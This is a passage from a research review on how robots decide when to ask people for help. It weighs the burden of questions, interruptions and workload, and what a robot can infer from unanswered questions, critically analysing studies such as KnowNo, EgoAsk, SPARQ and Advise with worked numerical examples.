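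They also prove that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of its tasks, provided that new situations resemble the examples and the person's help is accurate. In effect, the proof assumes that the person always replies and is always right (ρ = 1 and η = 1). If the designer chose 85%, the robot asked in 40% of tasks and the owner answered one question in ten wrongly, the guarantee would fall to 81%. The calculation leaves out the cost of asking, c, and counts bringing the wrong mug and ruining a laptop as equal failures.

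KnowNo is also designed to keep the average number of options in the set small, but a smaller average can come with more questions. If one situation leaves a single option and another leaves four, the average is 2.5 and the robot asks once. If both leave two options, the average is only 2 but the robot asks twice.

### What later methods count as effort

Several later methods try to reduce the number of questions directly. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to lower the help rate, the share of steps that need a person, and reports substantially lower rates than other ways of retraining it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) traces many needless questions to confidence scores that leave too many options in the set. It has the model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each, and then judge each option under each meaning, which also lowered the help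 rate.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks, because a doubtful movement may be harmless or may ruin the rest of the task.

A help rate measures how often the robot interrupts, but not how long each interruption lasts. Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, try to shorten each one. When their robot is unsure, it shows the person what it plans to do. If the plan is right, she approves it, and the robot stores it as a demonstration, which saves her from giving one. If the robot was supposed to pick up the mug but plans to pick up the bowl, she can relabel the plan as a correct way to pick up the bowl. She has to specify the right action herself only when the plan is wrong for the task. The robot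 also uses her responses to adjust how unsure it must be before asking, so that it catches a chosen share of its mistakes or meets a chosen success rate. ThriftyDAgger's budget, by contrast, stays the same however well the robot performs.

Another approach is to ask only when learning has stalled. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) introduced SPARQ, which has the robot ask if its performance drops by a set amount or stops improving for a set number of steps. SPARQ also limits the total number of questions and requires a pause after each one. In simulation, a robot arm learning to pick up a cube succeeded 61% of the time without help and every time with help, whichever way it chose its questions.

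SPARQ used 13.2% of the question budget, while a robot that always asked used 26.6% and one that asked at random used 12.6%. Even with 0.05 deducted per question, always asking scored highest (198.4), followed by random asking (196.6) and SPARQ (192.4). Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that in such a simple task, most moments are about equally good for a question, and they expect SPARQ to do better in harder tasks. They may be right, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer SPARQ to asking at random. A program answered the questions, so the experiment also did not measure anyone's effort. Another limitation is that SPARQ's trigger depends on a score that the robot can already observe. A coffee robot that kept getting faster along the short route would appear to be making progress, even if its owner disliked the route.

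### When people tried both

Human-gated and robot-gated teaching can be combined. In the study with Simon, 24 people each taught the robot four concepts with coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square. In one mode, Simon never asked anything, and in another, it asked for a particular example after each one the teacher gave. In a third, mixed mode, it asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing new or when more than 80% of the possible examples would have taught it nothing. In the fourth, it asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

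People taught more accurately when Simon could ask questions. Without questions, only six of the 24 taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much the robot had learned. The three modes with questions did not differ significantly in how well Simon learned, but people found teaching easiest when Simon asked every time. Some said, however, that they had only a peripheral role in that mode. When the researchers made people choose between the mixed mode and the one in which Simon waited for permission, two-thirds preferred the latter.

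Questions did not save significant time, because people went on teaching after Simon had already learned the concept. Teachers answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked every time than in the two modes that gave them more control. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that more of the questions in those two modes were uninformative, and that teachers who had taken charge early were reluctant to give up control. However, everyone taught without questions first, and each mode always used the same concept, so practice or an easier concept may explain some of the differences between modes.

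*EgoAsk* compared user-led teaching with questions asked during a task and questions asked after it. Eighteen people wore smart glasses while they put away everyday objects in a simulated home, five objects for each method. They told a robot who owned the objects, what the objects were for and where they belonged. The EgoAsk system, which asked during the task, scored each possible question from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person was doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot later, then multiplied the two scores. If every question scored zero, it asked nothing for the moment.

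| Measure | User-led | Questions after the task | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (1–7) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Effort of tracking what the robot lacked (1–7) | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Interruption (1–7) | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly, but participants found it significantly harder to track what the robot still needed to learn in user-led teaching. There is only tentative evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive. One participant accepted the interruptions because they avoided worry afterwards about what was missing. Another preferred to answer later, sitting somewhere comfortable, and a third wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy.

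This is a fair objection to the idea that people always know best what to teach. They may know their own habits without knowing which ones a robot needs to learn. One participant realised only when the robot asked that it needed to know what a laptop was mainly used for. But participants in the study had to teach the robot in advance. An owner who catches the arm as it nears her laptop does not need to track what the robot doesn't know, because she can see its mistake. The participants were also aged 19 to 33, most were students, and they were pretending that the objects were theirs. Eleven first choices after one short session do not show how people would feel about such questions after a month at home.

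### Learning without asking

A robot could avoid both questions and supervision by learning from what people already do. If the owner winces as the cup passes her laptop, the robot might infer that she minds. Suppose people who mind wince half the time, and people who don't mind wince 10% of the time because of something on the screen. After a wince, the robot's estimate of the probability that she minds rises from 40% to 77%. This takes no effort from her, but the robot has to carry the cup near her laptop to get the reaction, and it needs a camera on her face. It also learns from anyone in view, so a nervous guest's wince could change the route it takes with the owner's coffee.

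Learning from ordinary behaviour can be safer because the robot does not have to make a mistake first. *EgoAsk* describes earlier systems that infer who owns an object from who carries it, and others that learn daily routines from where objects are at different times. This saves the owner from explaining things she does every day. But a person who empties the dishwasher carries everyone's cups. Whoever does most of the housework also provides most of the evidence, so the robot may treat one person's habits as the wishes of the whole household.

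The arrangement of a home also holds evidence of past choices, and some robots use current and earlier arrangements to learn where people like to keep things. If there is always a clear space around the laptop, the owner may be keeping drinks away from it, or she may just need room for her mouse. A tidy shelf could reflect the taste of a cleaner or a previous tenant. Some arrangements reflect nobody's preference. One *EgoAsk* participant described placing small objects "without thinking, just putting it down", which a robot cannot distinguish from a considered choice.

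A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, could answer in the owner's place. It replies at once and can be asked any number of questions. It can also detect relevant details, such as a lid on the cup or a closed laptop. But *EgoAsk* cites research showing that current models can't reliably tell from an object's appearance who owns it or how that person uses it. When a model has only general knowledge to go on, its answer reflects what people usually want, as portrayed in its training data.

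Suppose the coffee robot is 60% sure that the owner does not mind because 60% of owners don't. A model with only this information will always predict that she does not mind, and it will be right about 60% of owners. Its prediction is useless to the robot, however easy it is to get, just as a reply from an owner with 60% accuracy would be. The robot will take the short route every time for the 40% of owners who do mind.

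Models of people are still useful for testing robots. Jiang and colleagues used data from 27 people to train two models that simulate operators, one of where novices send a robot and one of where experts do. This let them compare rules for sending alerts many times without tiring anyone. Imitating a typical novice or expert was enough for that purpose, but an owner wants the robot to learn her own preferences.

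EgoAsk uses a language model to prepare its questions but stores only what the person tells it. For each fact the robot might need, the model generates two possible answers and works out how each would change what the robot does. In the coffee example, the two answers lead to different routes, so the robot would ask the owner.

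## Whether burden can be reduced to one number

Whether the question about the laptop is worth asking still depends on c, the cost of asking. Designers have mostly made this number up, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did for INQUIRE. An owner can find one question quick but infuriating and another slow but pleasant. A single number can cover both only if she would trade irritation for time at a steady rate.

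### What the burden consists of

| Part of the burden | With the coffee | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering time | The seconds she spends comparing two routes | A clock |
| Mental effort | Working out which route she prefers | NASA-TLX ratings, or reaction time on a second task |
| Physical effort | Guiding the arm around the laptop | NASA-TLX ratings, or the force she applies |
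| Interruption | Losing her place in an email | Speed and errors on the interrupted task, ratings of annoyance and anxiety |
| Monitoring | Watching the cup cross the table | Time spent watching, or performance on a side task |
| Fatigue | Answering the tenth question of the morning | Changes over a session, or how many people give up |

Two measures of the same part of burden can give opposite results. Koppol and colleagues asked people to rate their mental effort and also had them press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, since people usually react more slowly when their minds are busy. In the caption task, people reacted fastest during the type of question they had rated hardest, which would make it the most demanding type by ratings and the least by reaction time. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the hard questions and so had more chances to respond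 to the circle.

The order of the types also changed with the task. People landing the simulated spacecraft liked giving demonstrations best, then comparisons, then thumbs-up judgements. People captioning images had the opposite preferences. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, states that demonstrations burden people more than instructions do because they require continuous focus. That is plausible when someone has to guide a heavy arm, but it gives no reason to count a demonstration as four times the burden of a thumbs-up when both take a few key presses.

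Fatigue can easily go unrecorded. Koppol and colleagues recruited 150 people and discarded partial or duplicate submissions, which left 144. This is normal practice, but it would have removed anyone who gave up because the questions were too tiring.

### Three ways to ask people with paralysis

Answering questions is much more burdensome for some people than for the students and online workers who take part in most studies. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways of asking ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. The robot fetched objects for the user, and participants had to say how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep.

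Each person used all three methods, in varying order. In the questionnaire, they chose a setting for each behaviour in seven situations. In the pairwise method, they compared two versions of the robot's behaviour at a time. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, so the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes. In the third method, people watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they thought. A language model then used a framework from occupational therapy to sort their remarks into physical and psychological needs, and turned them into rules such as keeping further away when approaching from the side.

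| Method | Average time | How much people finished |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Pairwise comparison | 30 min (stopped) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Free language | 6 min 16 s | All of it |

Free language scored better than pairwise comparison on every part of the NASA-TLX. It took two minutes longer than the questionnaire but scored lower on mental and physical demand. Its average effort and frustration scores were slightly higher, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just finished the pairwise comparisons and was still exhausted. Without that participant, both averages were lower than the questionnaire's. The paper calls the reduction in workload significant, but it shows the scores only in a chart and reports no statistical test of them.

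The questionnaire would therefore rank first on time alone, but free language would rank first on mental demand. The comparison with the pairwise method is less informative, because few designers would ask about every pair. All 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours at the participants' pace of about 44 seconds each, but a robot that chose its comparisons well could have asked eight of them in the time that free language took. Shankar and colleagues believe that even well-chosen comparisons would be too demanding for these users, but they did not test this.

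The study also does not show which method learned people's preferences most accurately, because the pairwise data were incomplete and the researchers did not compare the resulting behaviour. They checked the translation from words to rules. Two experts found that all 42 preferences the model had inferred reached the final rules intact, and a second language model scored deliberately damaged rules with 97% accuracy. Participants also mostly approved of the rules made from their own remarks. These are good signs, but participants might have approved of rules from the questionnaire too. They had also only watched recorded videos, in which a person controlled the robot's arm, and someone may feel differently about a robot's speed when it is driving towards her wheelchair.

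### What an interruption does

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) measured how much the timing of a request matters. Fifty people did short computer tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers in their heads or filling in a form. Now and then a window appeared with a news summary to read or a decision to make about some shares. Half the participants saw the window during a task, and half saw it between tasks.

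People took 3 to 27% longer to finish a task when the window appeared in the middle of it, not counting the time they spent on the window, but they did not slow down when it appeared between tasks. The mid-task group also made about twice as many errors, and their anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose by 11.7 points over the session, compared with 6.3 for the other group. The mid-task group made as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were holding back some attention in case another window appeared.

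Measuring only time would have missed most of this harm, which was in errors, annoyance and anxiety. The mid-task group dealt with the windows about 15% faster than the other group, probably because they wanted to get back to work, though this difference was only marginally significant. A news summary in mid-task slowed people by an average of 4.4 seconds on the main task, but they finished the summary 4.1 seconds sooner than people who saw it between tasks. For decisions about shares, the main task took 3.0 seconds longer and the decision 3.1 seconds less. The paper does not compare these losses and gains, but together they suggest that bad timing added almost no time overall. A robot that measured burden only by answering time would learn that the middle of a task is the least burdensome time to ask.

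Performance on the interrupted task can be just as misleading. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 people walk to a workstation while remembering ten words. A robot fetched the pen that each station required and, on 15 of the 16 trips, asked where the person was going. The researchers varied the question's wording, its timing and the robot's distance. People's recall was only slightly worse when the robot asked, but they rated the robot significantly less helpful.

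The study's design may explain part of that result. The trip without a question always came first. The robot was also programmed to bring the right pen whatever the person answered, so nobody saw a question improve what it did. An owner might rate a question about her laptop more favorably if the robot then changed its route.

People also kept up their performance in two other studies. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a mobile robot tried to predict when it could interrupt people, and better timing improved the robot's own performance. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (2023), Dahiya, Cai and colleagues had 39 people monitor several robots while also correcting robot faults or answering messages, and found no significant change in how well the people did. But people can keep up their performance by trying harder, and a performance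 score does not measure the burden of that extra effort.

### Whether fewer interactions are always better

Findings like these have led many designers to minimise interaction. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) dispute this approach in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*. They argue that burden depends on how an interaction works as well as how often it happens, and that a robot can't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't detected, such as mishearing an order.

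Their robot waiter took orders and served items in a mock restaurant. In one version, customers had a tablet with a single button that signaled only that the robot had made a mistake. A language model then inferred the likely mistake and made a new plan, so customers did not have to explain what had gone wrong.

| Measure | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Orders served correctly | 21 of 38 | 43 of 50 |
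| Robot's behaviour felt unexpected (1–5) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Anxious about the robot at times (1–5) | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Customers pressed the button only eight times in 50 tasks. Terashima and colleagues conclude that simply having a way to correct the robot made people less anxious. This is plausible, and customers without a button averaged 4.5 out of 5 when asked whether they had wanted to correct the robot or give it more instructions. But the two versions had different customers, with 36 questionnaires from each, and customers may have been calmer with the button version because the robot made fewer mistakes in it. Eight of that version's 43 successes came from the button. Without them the robot would still have served 70% of orders correctly, compared with 55% in the version without a button, so something else also differed between the two, if only by chance.

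The study did not measure workload or the effort of monitoring the robot, and eight presses are too few to show that frequent interactions are harmless. The customers were watching the robot closely at an event, yet some missed its mistakes. The results are still a fair reason to object to measuring burden by the number of interactions. Jiang and colleagues also found that operators reported the most workload when the robot never asked for help. An owner who is anxious about her laptop may value a stop button she never presses more than being asked one fewer question.

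### Predicting the workload of a question

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the burden of a question and have the robot weigh it when deciding whether to ask. Their robot helps feed people who can't feed themselves. It can pick up a piece of food with a fork in six ways, and it can ask the person which one to use.

The researchers first ran an online study with 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them and three occupational therapists who simulated them. For about an hour and a half, the participants answered questions from a "robot" every minute or two. Some questions were multiple choice, some asked them to draw a box around a piece of food, and some asked them to explain in their own words why the robot had failed. Meanwhile, they had nothing else to do, or had to add numbers, or had to transcribe a video. After each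 question they rated their workload, and the researchers combined three of the ratings into a score from 0 to 1:

workload = 0.4 × mental demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort

They then fitted a model that predicts this score from the person's initial workload, the type and difficulty of the question, and what else she is doing.

To decide whether to ask, the robot compares its two most promising actions. It takes a pessimistic estimate of the better one and an optimistic estimate of the other, and asks if

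optimistic estimate of the second-best − pessimistic estimate of the best > w × predicted workload

Here w is a scaling factor, unrelated to the laptop weight. Suppose the robot gives its best action a 70% chance of success and the next best 60%, each give or take 20 percentage points. The gap between the top of the next best action's range and the bottom of the best action's range is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the predicted workload is 0.4, the robot asks when w is 0.5 and acts alone when w is 1.

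Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, each tried three versions of a real robot with plates of banana, carrot and cantaloupe.

| Average per plate of three foods | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Foods picked up | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Change in workload | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

The selective robot picked up significantly more food than the one that never asked, and it added significantly less workload than the one that always asked. It asked mostly about the banana, which is soft and hard to spear, and handled the other foods on its own.

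This is good evidence for asking selectively, but it does not show that predicting workload helped, because no other version used the same rule with a fixed penalty for asking. The penalty also hardly varied during the meal, so the robot worked well with something close to a fixed one. The robot assumed that every question was easy and multiple choice, that the person had nothing else to do and that their workload started at 0.5. For the participant with multiple sclerosis, the model also left out earlier questions, so the predicted workload was the same every time. For the other 18, it could change only if the robot had asked something within about the last 40 seconds.

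The rating formula also gives no weight to frustration, although Banerjee and colleagues asked about it, so an easy but maddening question counts as a small burden. Someone also still has to choose how much workload a successful bite is worth. In one set of simulations, based on ratings from people with mobility limitations and the therapists, the robot that never asked scored best when task success had a weight of 0.6 or less, and the robot that always asked scored best when the weight was 0.8 or more. The workload data were the same in both cases, so they could not settle whether the robot should ask. That depended on the weight given to success, and nobody had measured what it should be.

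### Testing a single price

A single price per question could fail in several ways, and these studies allow at least a rough test of three of them.

Over a few minutes, it seems reasonable to treat each question as adding the same burden. Compared with the robot that never asked, the robot that always asked added 0.14 to workload per question, and the selective robot added 0.13. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The gap would be larger if each question added more burden than the last. In the online study, models that used up to five minutes of earlier questions also predicted people's ratings no better than a model that used only the current question.

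Reducing burden to one number is more doubtful over longer periods. One participant with paralysis was exhausted after half an hour of comparisons, and the office workers whom Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed were less willing to help a robot that had asked recently or often. None of these studies followed people through weeks of questions at home, where fatigue would matter most to an owner.

The timing of a request clearly affects how annoying it is. On Bailey and Konstan's annoyance scale, which ran from 1 to 25, requests averaged 11.4 in mid-task and 7.3 between tasks. Across the two groups, they averaged 13.8 around the mental arithmetic and 5.8 around the form-filling. The kind of request made less difference, with averages of 11.2 for the news summaries and 9.2 for the decisions about shares. What people were doing therefore mattered more than what they were asked to do, although a news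 summary and a share decision are more alike than a thumbs-up and a demonstration. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001), in an earlier paper on the same experiment, also concluded that the disruption depends on a person's mental load when the interruption comes. A coffee robot should count a question as a greater burden while its owner is adding up her expenses, or wait a few seconds until she has finished.

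The evidence on differences between people is harder to interpret. In the online study, average workload was 0.36 for people without mobility limitations and 0.40 for people with them. This gap is statistically significant but small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of almost 0.3 in both groups. The two scores also do not measure quite the same thing, because the first group rated how mentally demanding a question was, while the second rated how mentally or physically demanding it was.

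That small gap grew much larger when the researchers turned the ratings into models for their simulations. A simulated user whose burden started at 0.5 and who answered a question about every food ended at about 0.23 under the model for people without limitations, and at 1.0, the maximum, under the model for people with limitations. The selective robot asked about 87% of the foods under the first model and 33% under the second. Two groups with such similar ratings seem unlikely to react so differently to the same meal. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their models can behave in unintuitive ways over a series of questions. A designer who used a separate burden estimate for disabled users on this basis might give them a robot that asks too little and drops their food.

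Individuals may well differ more than these groups. When the real robot asked about all three foods, the change in workload had a standard deviation of 0.31 across the 19 people, although everyone had answered the same number of questions of the same kind. Switching from always asking to asking selectively changed the average by only 0.18. Some of the spread between people is noise in the ratings, but some is probably real. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every version, and the researchers suggest this may be because the participant was used to asking other people for help every day.

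It is not yet known whether people differ more than interaction types do. Koppol and colleagues found significant differences between types but did not compare them with the differences between people. Data from the online feeding study could show which are larger, because its participants answered all three kinds of question many times. However, the paper reports averages for the two groups but not how much of the variation came from the person and how much from the question.

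### Data that would fix a price

More workload ratings would not be enough to set c, because it has to be in the same units as coffees and laptops. Researchers could find the exchange rate by offering people choices between a question and a risk. Suppose the owner, at breakfast, would just as soon answer a question as accept a 1-in-20 chance of losing a prompt coffee worth 10. Her c is then 0.5. If during a call she would accept a 1-in-4 chance to avoid the same question, her c is 2.5. If asking about the laptop is worth 1.5 before the cost, as in the original example, the robot should ask at breakfast and keep quiet during the call. (These figures are invented, and during a call her response probability and accuracy would probably fall too.)

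To learn how the burden of a question changes, researchers would need to follow the same households for weeks and randomly vary the number, type and timing of the questions. They would have to keep the robot equally competent throughout, or people's ratings would mix the burden of its questions with their annoyance at its mistakes. They should also count the questions people ignore and the days they switch the robot off, since the people who find the robot most tiring may stop filling in questionnaires.

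A single number for burden can be useful without being exact. If a question is worth 1.5, the robot should ask it whether the burden, c, is 0.2 or 1.2. The best test of a single number would be to run it alongside a detailed model of the same owner and measure how often the two lead to different decisions, and how much she loses when they do.

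## What an unanswered question costs and tells the robot

A question can interrupt an owner even if she never answers it. She may look up from her call, see that the robot is asking about the laptop, and go back to the call without answering, having lost her place and taught the robot nothing. Yet the planning model that Rosenthal and colleagues built for office robots assigns no cost to an unanswered request, because they assume that it did not bother the person.

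### Whether silence is free

The assumption suits the building they had in mind. When a robot asks for help outside an office and gets no reply, the office is often empty, so the question disturbs nobody. Penalizing the robot for unanswered questions would steer it away from people who are seldom in, although trying their offices does no harm.

The assumption fits a home less well. Players in Nanavati and colleagues' virtual office ignored nearly half of the robot's requests even though they were at their screens, and Bailey and Konstan's results suggest that just expecting an interruption can lead to errors. The robot also has to wait before it can conclude that no reply is coming, which delays its task.

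Free silence has a larger effect on the decision to ask than it might seem. In the original laptop example, the robot paid c for every question, so it asked when ρ(10η − 6) > c. If it pays only when the owner replies, the condition becomes

ρ(10η − 6 − c) > 0

and her response probability no longer matters. With η = 0.9 and c = 1, the bracket is worth 2, so the robot should ask an owner who replies to one request in twenty. She would hear about twenty requests for every answer she gave. If each unanswered request costs s, the robot should ask only when

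ρ(10η − 6 − c) > (1 − ρ)s

For the owner who replies one time in twenty, a charge of just over 0.1 is enough to keep the robot quiet.

A reasonable value for s is the chance that she heard the question, multiplied by the cost of the interruption. If she is out of the room for nine in ten of the requests she doesn't answer, and each one she hears has a cost of 1, then s is 0.1 and the question is barely worth asking. A robot that can tell whether anyone is in the room can improve on this average by setting s to 0 when the room is empty and to the full cost of the interruption when it is occupied.

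### Two offices

A robot can also learn from silence, as in the small simulation Rosenthal and colleagues used to test their learning algorithm. A robot heads for one of two offices but ends up at the other a quarter of the time, and it cannot tell which one it has reached. It must then choose between two exits. The right exit earns a reward of +10 and the wrong one −10, and which exit is right depends on the office. The occupant of one office replies 70% of the time and the occupant of the other 40%, both always correctly. Each answered question subtracts 1 from the reward.

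If the robot never asks, it should assume that it reached the office it was heading for, which has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If it asks and hears nothing, it should assume the same. The table gives the results of asking.

| Result | Heading for the 70% occupant | Heading for the 40% occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replies (worth 9) | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Silence at the intended office (worth 10) | 22.5% | 45% |
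| Silence at the other office (worth −10) | 15% | 7.5% |
| Expected value | 6.375 | 8.025 |
| Expected value if silence also costs 1 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The robot does better by heading for the person who is less likely to answer. It takes the wrong exit only when it has strayed to the other office and nobody there replies, so it helps to have the more responsive person at that office. If the robot heads for the 40% occupant and hears no reply, its confidence that it reached the intended office rises from 75% to 86%, because that occupant is the less likely of the two to reply. If it heads for the 70% occupant, silence lowers its confidence to 60%.

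This preference does not depend on free silence. Heading for the less responsive person and asking remains the best plan until an unanswered question costs about 5.8, after which the robot should not ask at all. (These values follow from the published set-up, but they are not in the paper. Its average of 5.577 for a robot that knew the true response rates is well below 8.025, and the paper does not explain why.)

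With more extreme response rates, silence should change the robot's guess about where it is. Suppose the occupants replied 90% and 20% of the time and the robot headed for the first office. If no one replied, there would be a 73% chance that it was outside the second office, and it should choose its exit on that basis. A robot that kept to its first guess would average 5.3 instead of 7.8.

### Silence from a teacher

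In the two offices, whether a question goes unanswered depends on where the robot is. When a person is judging the robot's behaviour, her silence may also depend on whether she approves of it, and researchers disagree about how to treat that silence.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), describe a learner that gains experience by trial and error while a teacher labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". They give the teacher two separate parameters. The consistency C is the chance that a label is correct, and the likelihood L is the chance that she gives one at all, so C plays the role of η and L the role of ρ. Their algorithm, Advise, estimates the chance that an action is right from its labels alone:

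P(action is right) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If an owner with C = 0.8 has approved the short route three times and rejected it once, Δ is 2 and the probability is 94%. The algorithm also takes account of the labels on the alternatives, and multiplies the result by what the robot has learned from its own experience.

L does not appear in the formula. If the owner says nothing after ten deliveries, the estimate doesn't change, so the robot doesn't need to know how often she responds. Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a score on which 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. In Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.77 when the teacher labelled every action correctly and −0.01 when she labelled only a tenth of them, still correctly. Three methods that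 convert labels into rewards scored between −0.33 and −2.87 under the same conditions. Ignoring silence therefore protected Advise from harm, but Advise gained almost nothing from the few labels it received.

Even a one-in-ten chance of a reply may be optimistic for a household robot. In comments published by the NeurIPS conference, one reviewer asked for tests with chances below 1%.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that ignoring silence throws information away. Dog trainers often reward a correct response with a treat and do nothing after a mistake, so a dog can learn from the missing treat. Other teachers speak up only when something is wrong. To represent these habits, the researchers use three numbers: ε, the chance that the teacher misjudges an action; μ₊, the chance that she stays silent after an action she thinks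 is right; and μ₋, the chance that she stays silent after one she thinks is wrong. Then

P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the coffee robot is 60% sure that its owner does not mind it carrying the cup past her laptop. It does so, and she says nothing. The table shows what the robot should conclude from her silence, using ε = 0.05 and μ = 0.1 or 0.9 from the researchers' simulations. The last column counts the sessions in which volunteers used each strategy to teach an animated dog to chase rats.

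| Teacher's strategy | μ₊ | μ₋ | Robot's belief that she does not mind | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to right and wrong actions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% | 93 |
| Mostly praises right actions | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 125 |
| Mostly objects to wrong actions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 6 |

In another three sessions, the teacher seldom responded to anything. Teachers rarely objected only to mistakes, the strategy that would let a robot treat silence as approval. The volunteers included dog trainers, which probably explains some of the praise. In 188 of 213 sessions, paid online workers teaching a picture of a robot responded to both right and wrong actions, and a robot can learn little from such a teacher's silence. But all these people had sat down to teach and had a reward button in front of them. Hardly anyone praises a household machine each time it works, so objecting only to mistakes may be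 much more common in ordinary use.

A robot can try to work out its owner's habit. Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL algorithm considers every possible pair of μ values and gives more weight to those that fit the feedback so far. Situations where the right action is already clear are the most useful for learning the habit. Suppose the owner has told the robot which cupboard the mugs belong in. If she complains when it chooses a wrong cupboard but never comments when it chooses the right one, her silence about the laptop is probably approval.

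With I-SABL, the dog learned the whole behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. Most of the teachers in that comparison favoured praise, so silence was more informative than it would be with people who respond to everything. In a simulation with a teacher who mostly praised, I-SABL needed 69 steps to identify the goal, and the version that ignored silence needed 153. A version that assumed the teacher mostly objected failed in most runs because it treated her silence after each mistake as approval. If a mistake could ruin a laptop and the owner's feedback habit is uncertain, the robot should probably treat silence as uninformative, even though it will learn more slowly.

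The model also assumes that the teacher is watching. If the owner who mostly objects sees only half of the deliveries, her silence should raise the robot's belief to 71% instead of 90%. If she is equally likely to see or miss each delivery, independently of the others, ten silent deliveries should make the robot 99.5% sure that she doesn't mind. But if she was either at the table all morning or out all morning, with equal probability, the same ten silences should leave it only 65% sure. A robot that treats one long absence as ten separate approvals will become confident without evidence.

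### Reluctance and hard questions

Some people don't answer because of the question itself. Researchers in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled, long assumed a single labeller who always answers, is never wrong and costs the same for every question. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) dropped all four assumptions in *Proactive learning*.

Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, combined these difficulties in one planning model. Each pairing of a question with a labeller gets a score:

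score = P(reply) × P(reply is correct) × value of the label ÷ cost

If nobody knows the chance of a reply in advance, the program sorts its questions into clusters of similar ones and asks about an example near the centre of each. When a question goes unanswered, the program lowers its estimate of the chance of a reply for the whole neighbourhood. Under its formula, the estimate falls to 27% for a nearly identical question but stays at 50% for one at the edge of the neighbourhood. The program also reduces the reward for turning to a reluctant labeller straight after an unanswered question.

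Wray and Zilberstein call the assumption behind these estimates strong. It holds for an owner who finds questions about her laptop intrusive and ignores all of them. But if she ignored the first one because the doorbell rang, the robot will avoid the topic for no reason. The score also multiplies the chance of a reply by the chance that it is correct, so a wrong label counts as no worse than a missing one, even though in the laptop example a wrong answer can cause harm that a missing answer can't.

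A person may also leave a question unanswered because it is hard, and the robot can learn from that. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies labellers who abstain more often as an example gets closer to the boundary between two answers. Suppose the closest the owner will accept coffee to her laptop is somewhere between 0 and 40 centimetres, and the robot asks repeatedly about 10, 20 and 30 centimetres. If she answers significantly more often about 10 than about 20, her limit must be closer to 20 than to 10, so the robot can rule out everything below 10. This narrows the range by a quarter using only how often she answers. Similarly, if she answers significantly more often about 30 than about 20, the robot can rule out everything above 30. It also uses the answers themselves when they are clear enough, and repeats the process on the smaller range.

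Using a person's abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions a robot needs to ask. Suppose that her chance of answering and her advantage over guessing are both zero at her limit and grow in proportion to the distance from it. According to the published bounds, a robot that relies on her answers then needs about eight times as many questions to halve its error, while one that uses her abstentions needs only about twice as many. The algorithm does not have to know her abstention rate beforehand. But the abstentions don't help the robot locate her limit if she abstains equally often at the limit and on either side of it.

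This method faces two obstacles in the home. First, the labeller in the model abstains openly, much as a person does by answering "About Equal", but a household robot may get no reply and have no way to tell whether the question was hard or the owner was out. Second, the method needs many independent responses to the same question. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that repeating a question is pointless, and an owner who has just declined to say whether 20 centimetres is acceptable seems unlikely to want to be asked twelve more times. The method is better suited to pooling responses from many people.

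A program can estimate an unknown pattern of abstentions as it learns. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) presents two algorithms that choose examples by how much they reveal about both the labels and the labeller's abstention rate.

### Staying calibrated when feedback is intermittent

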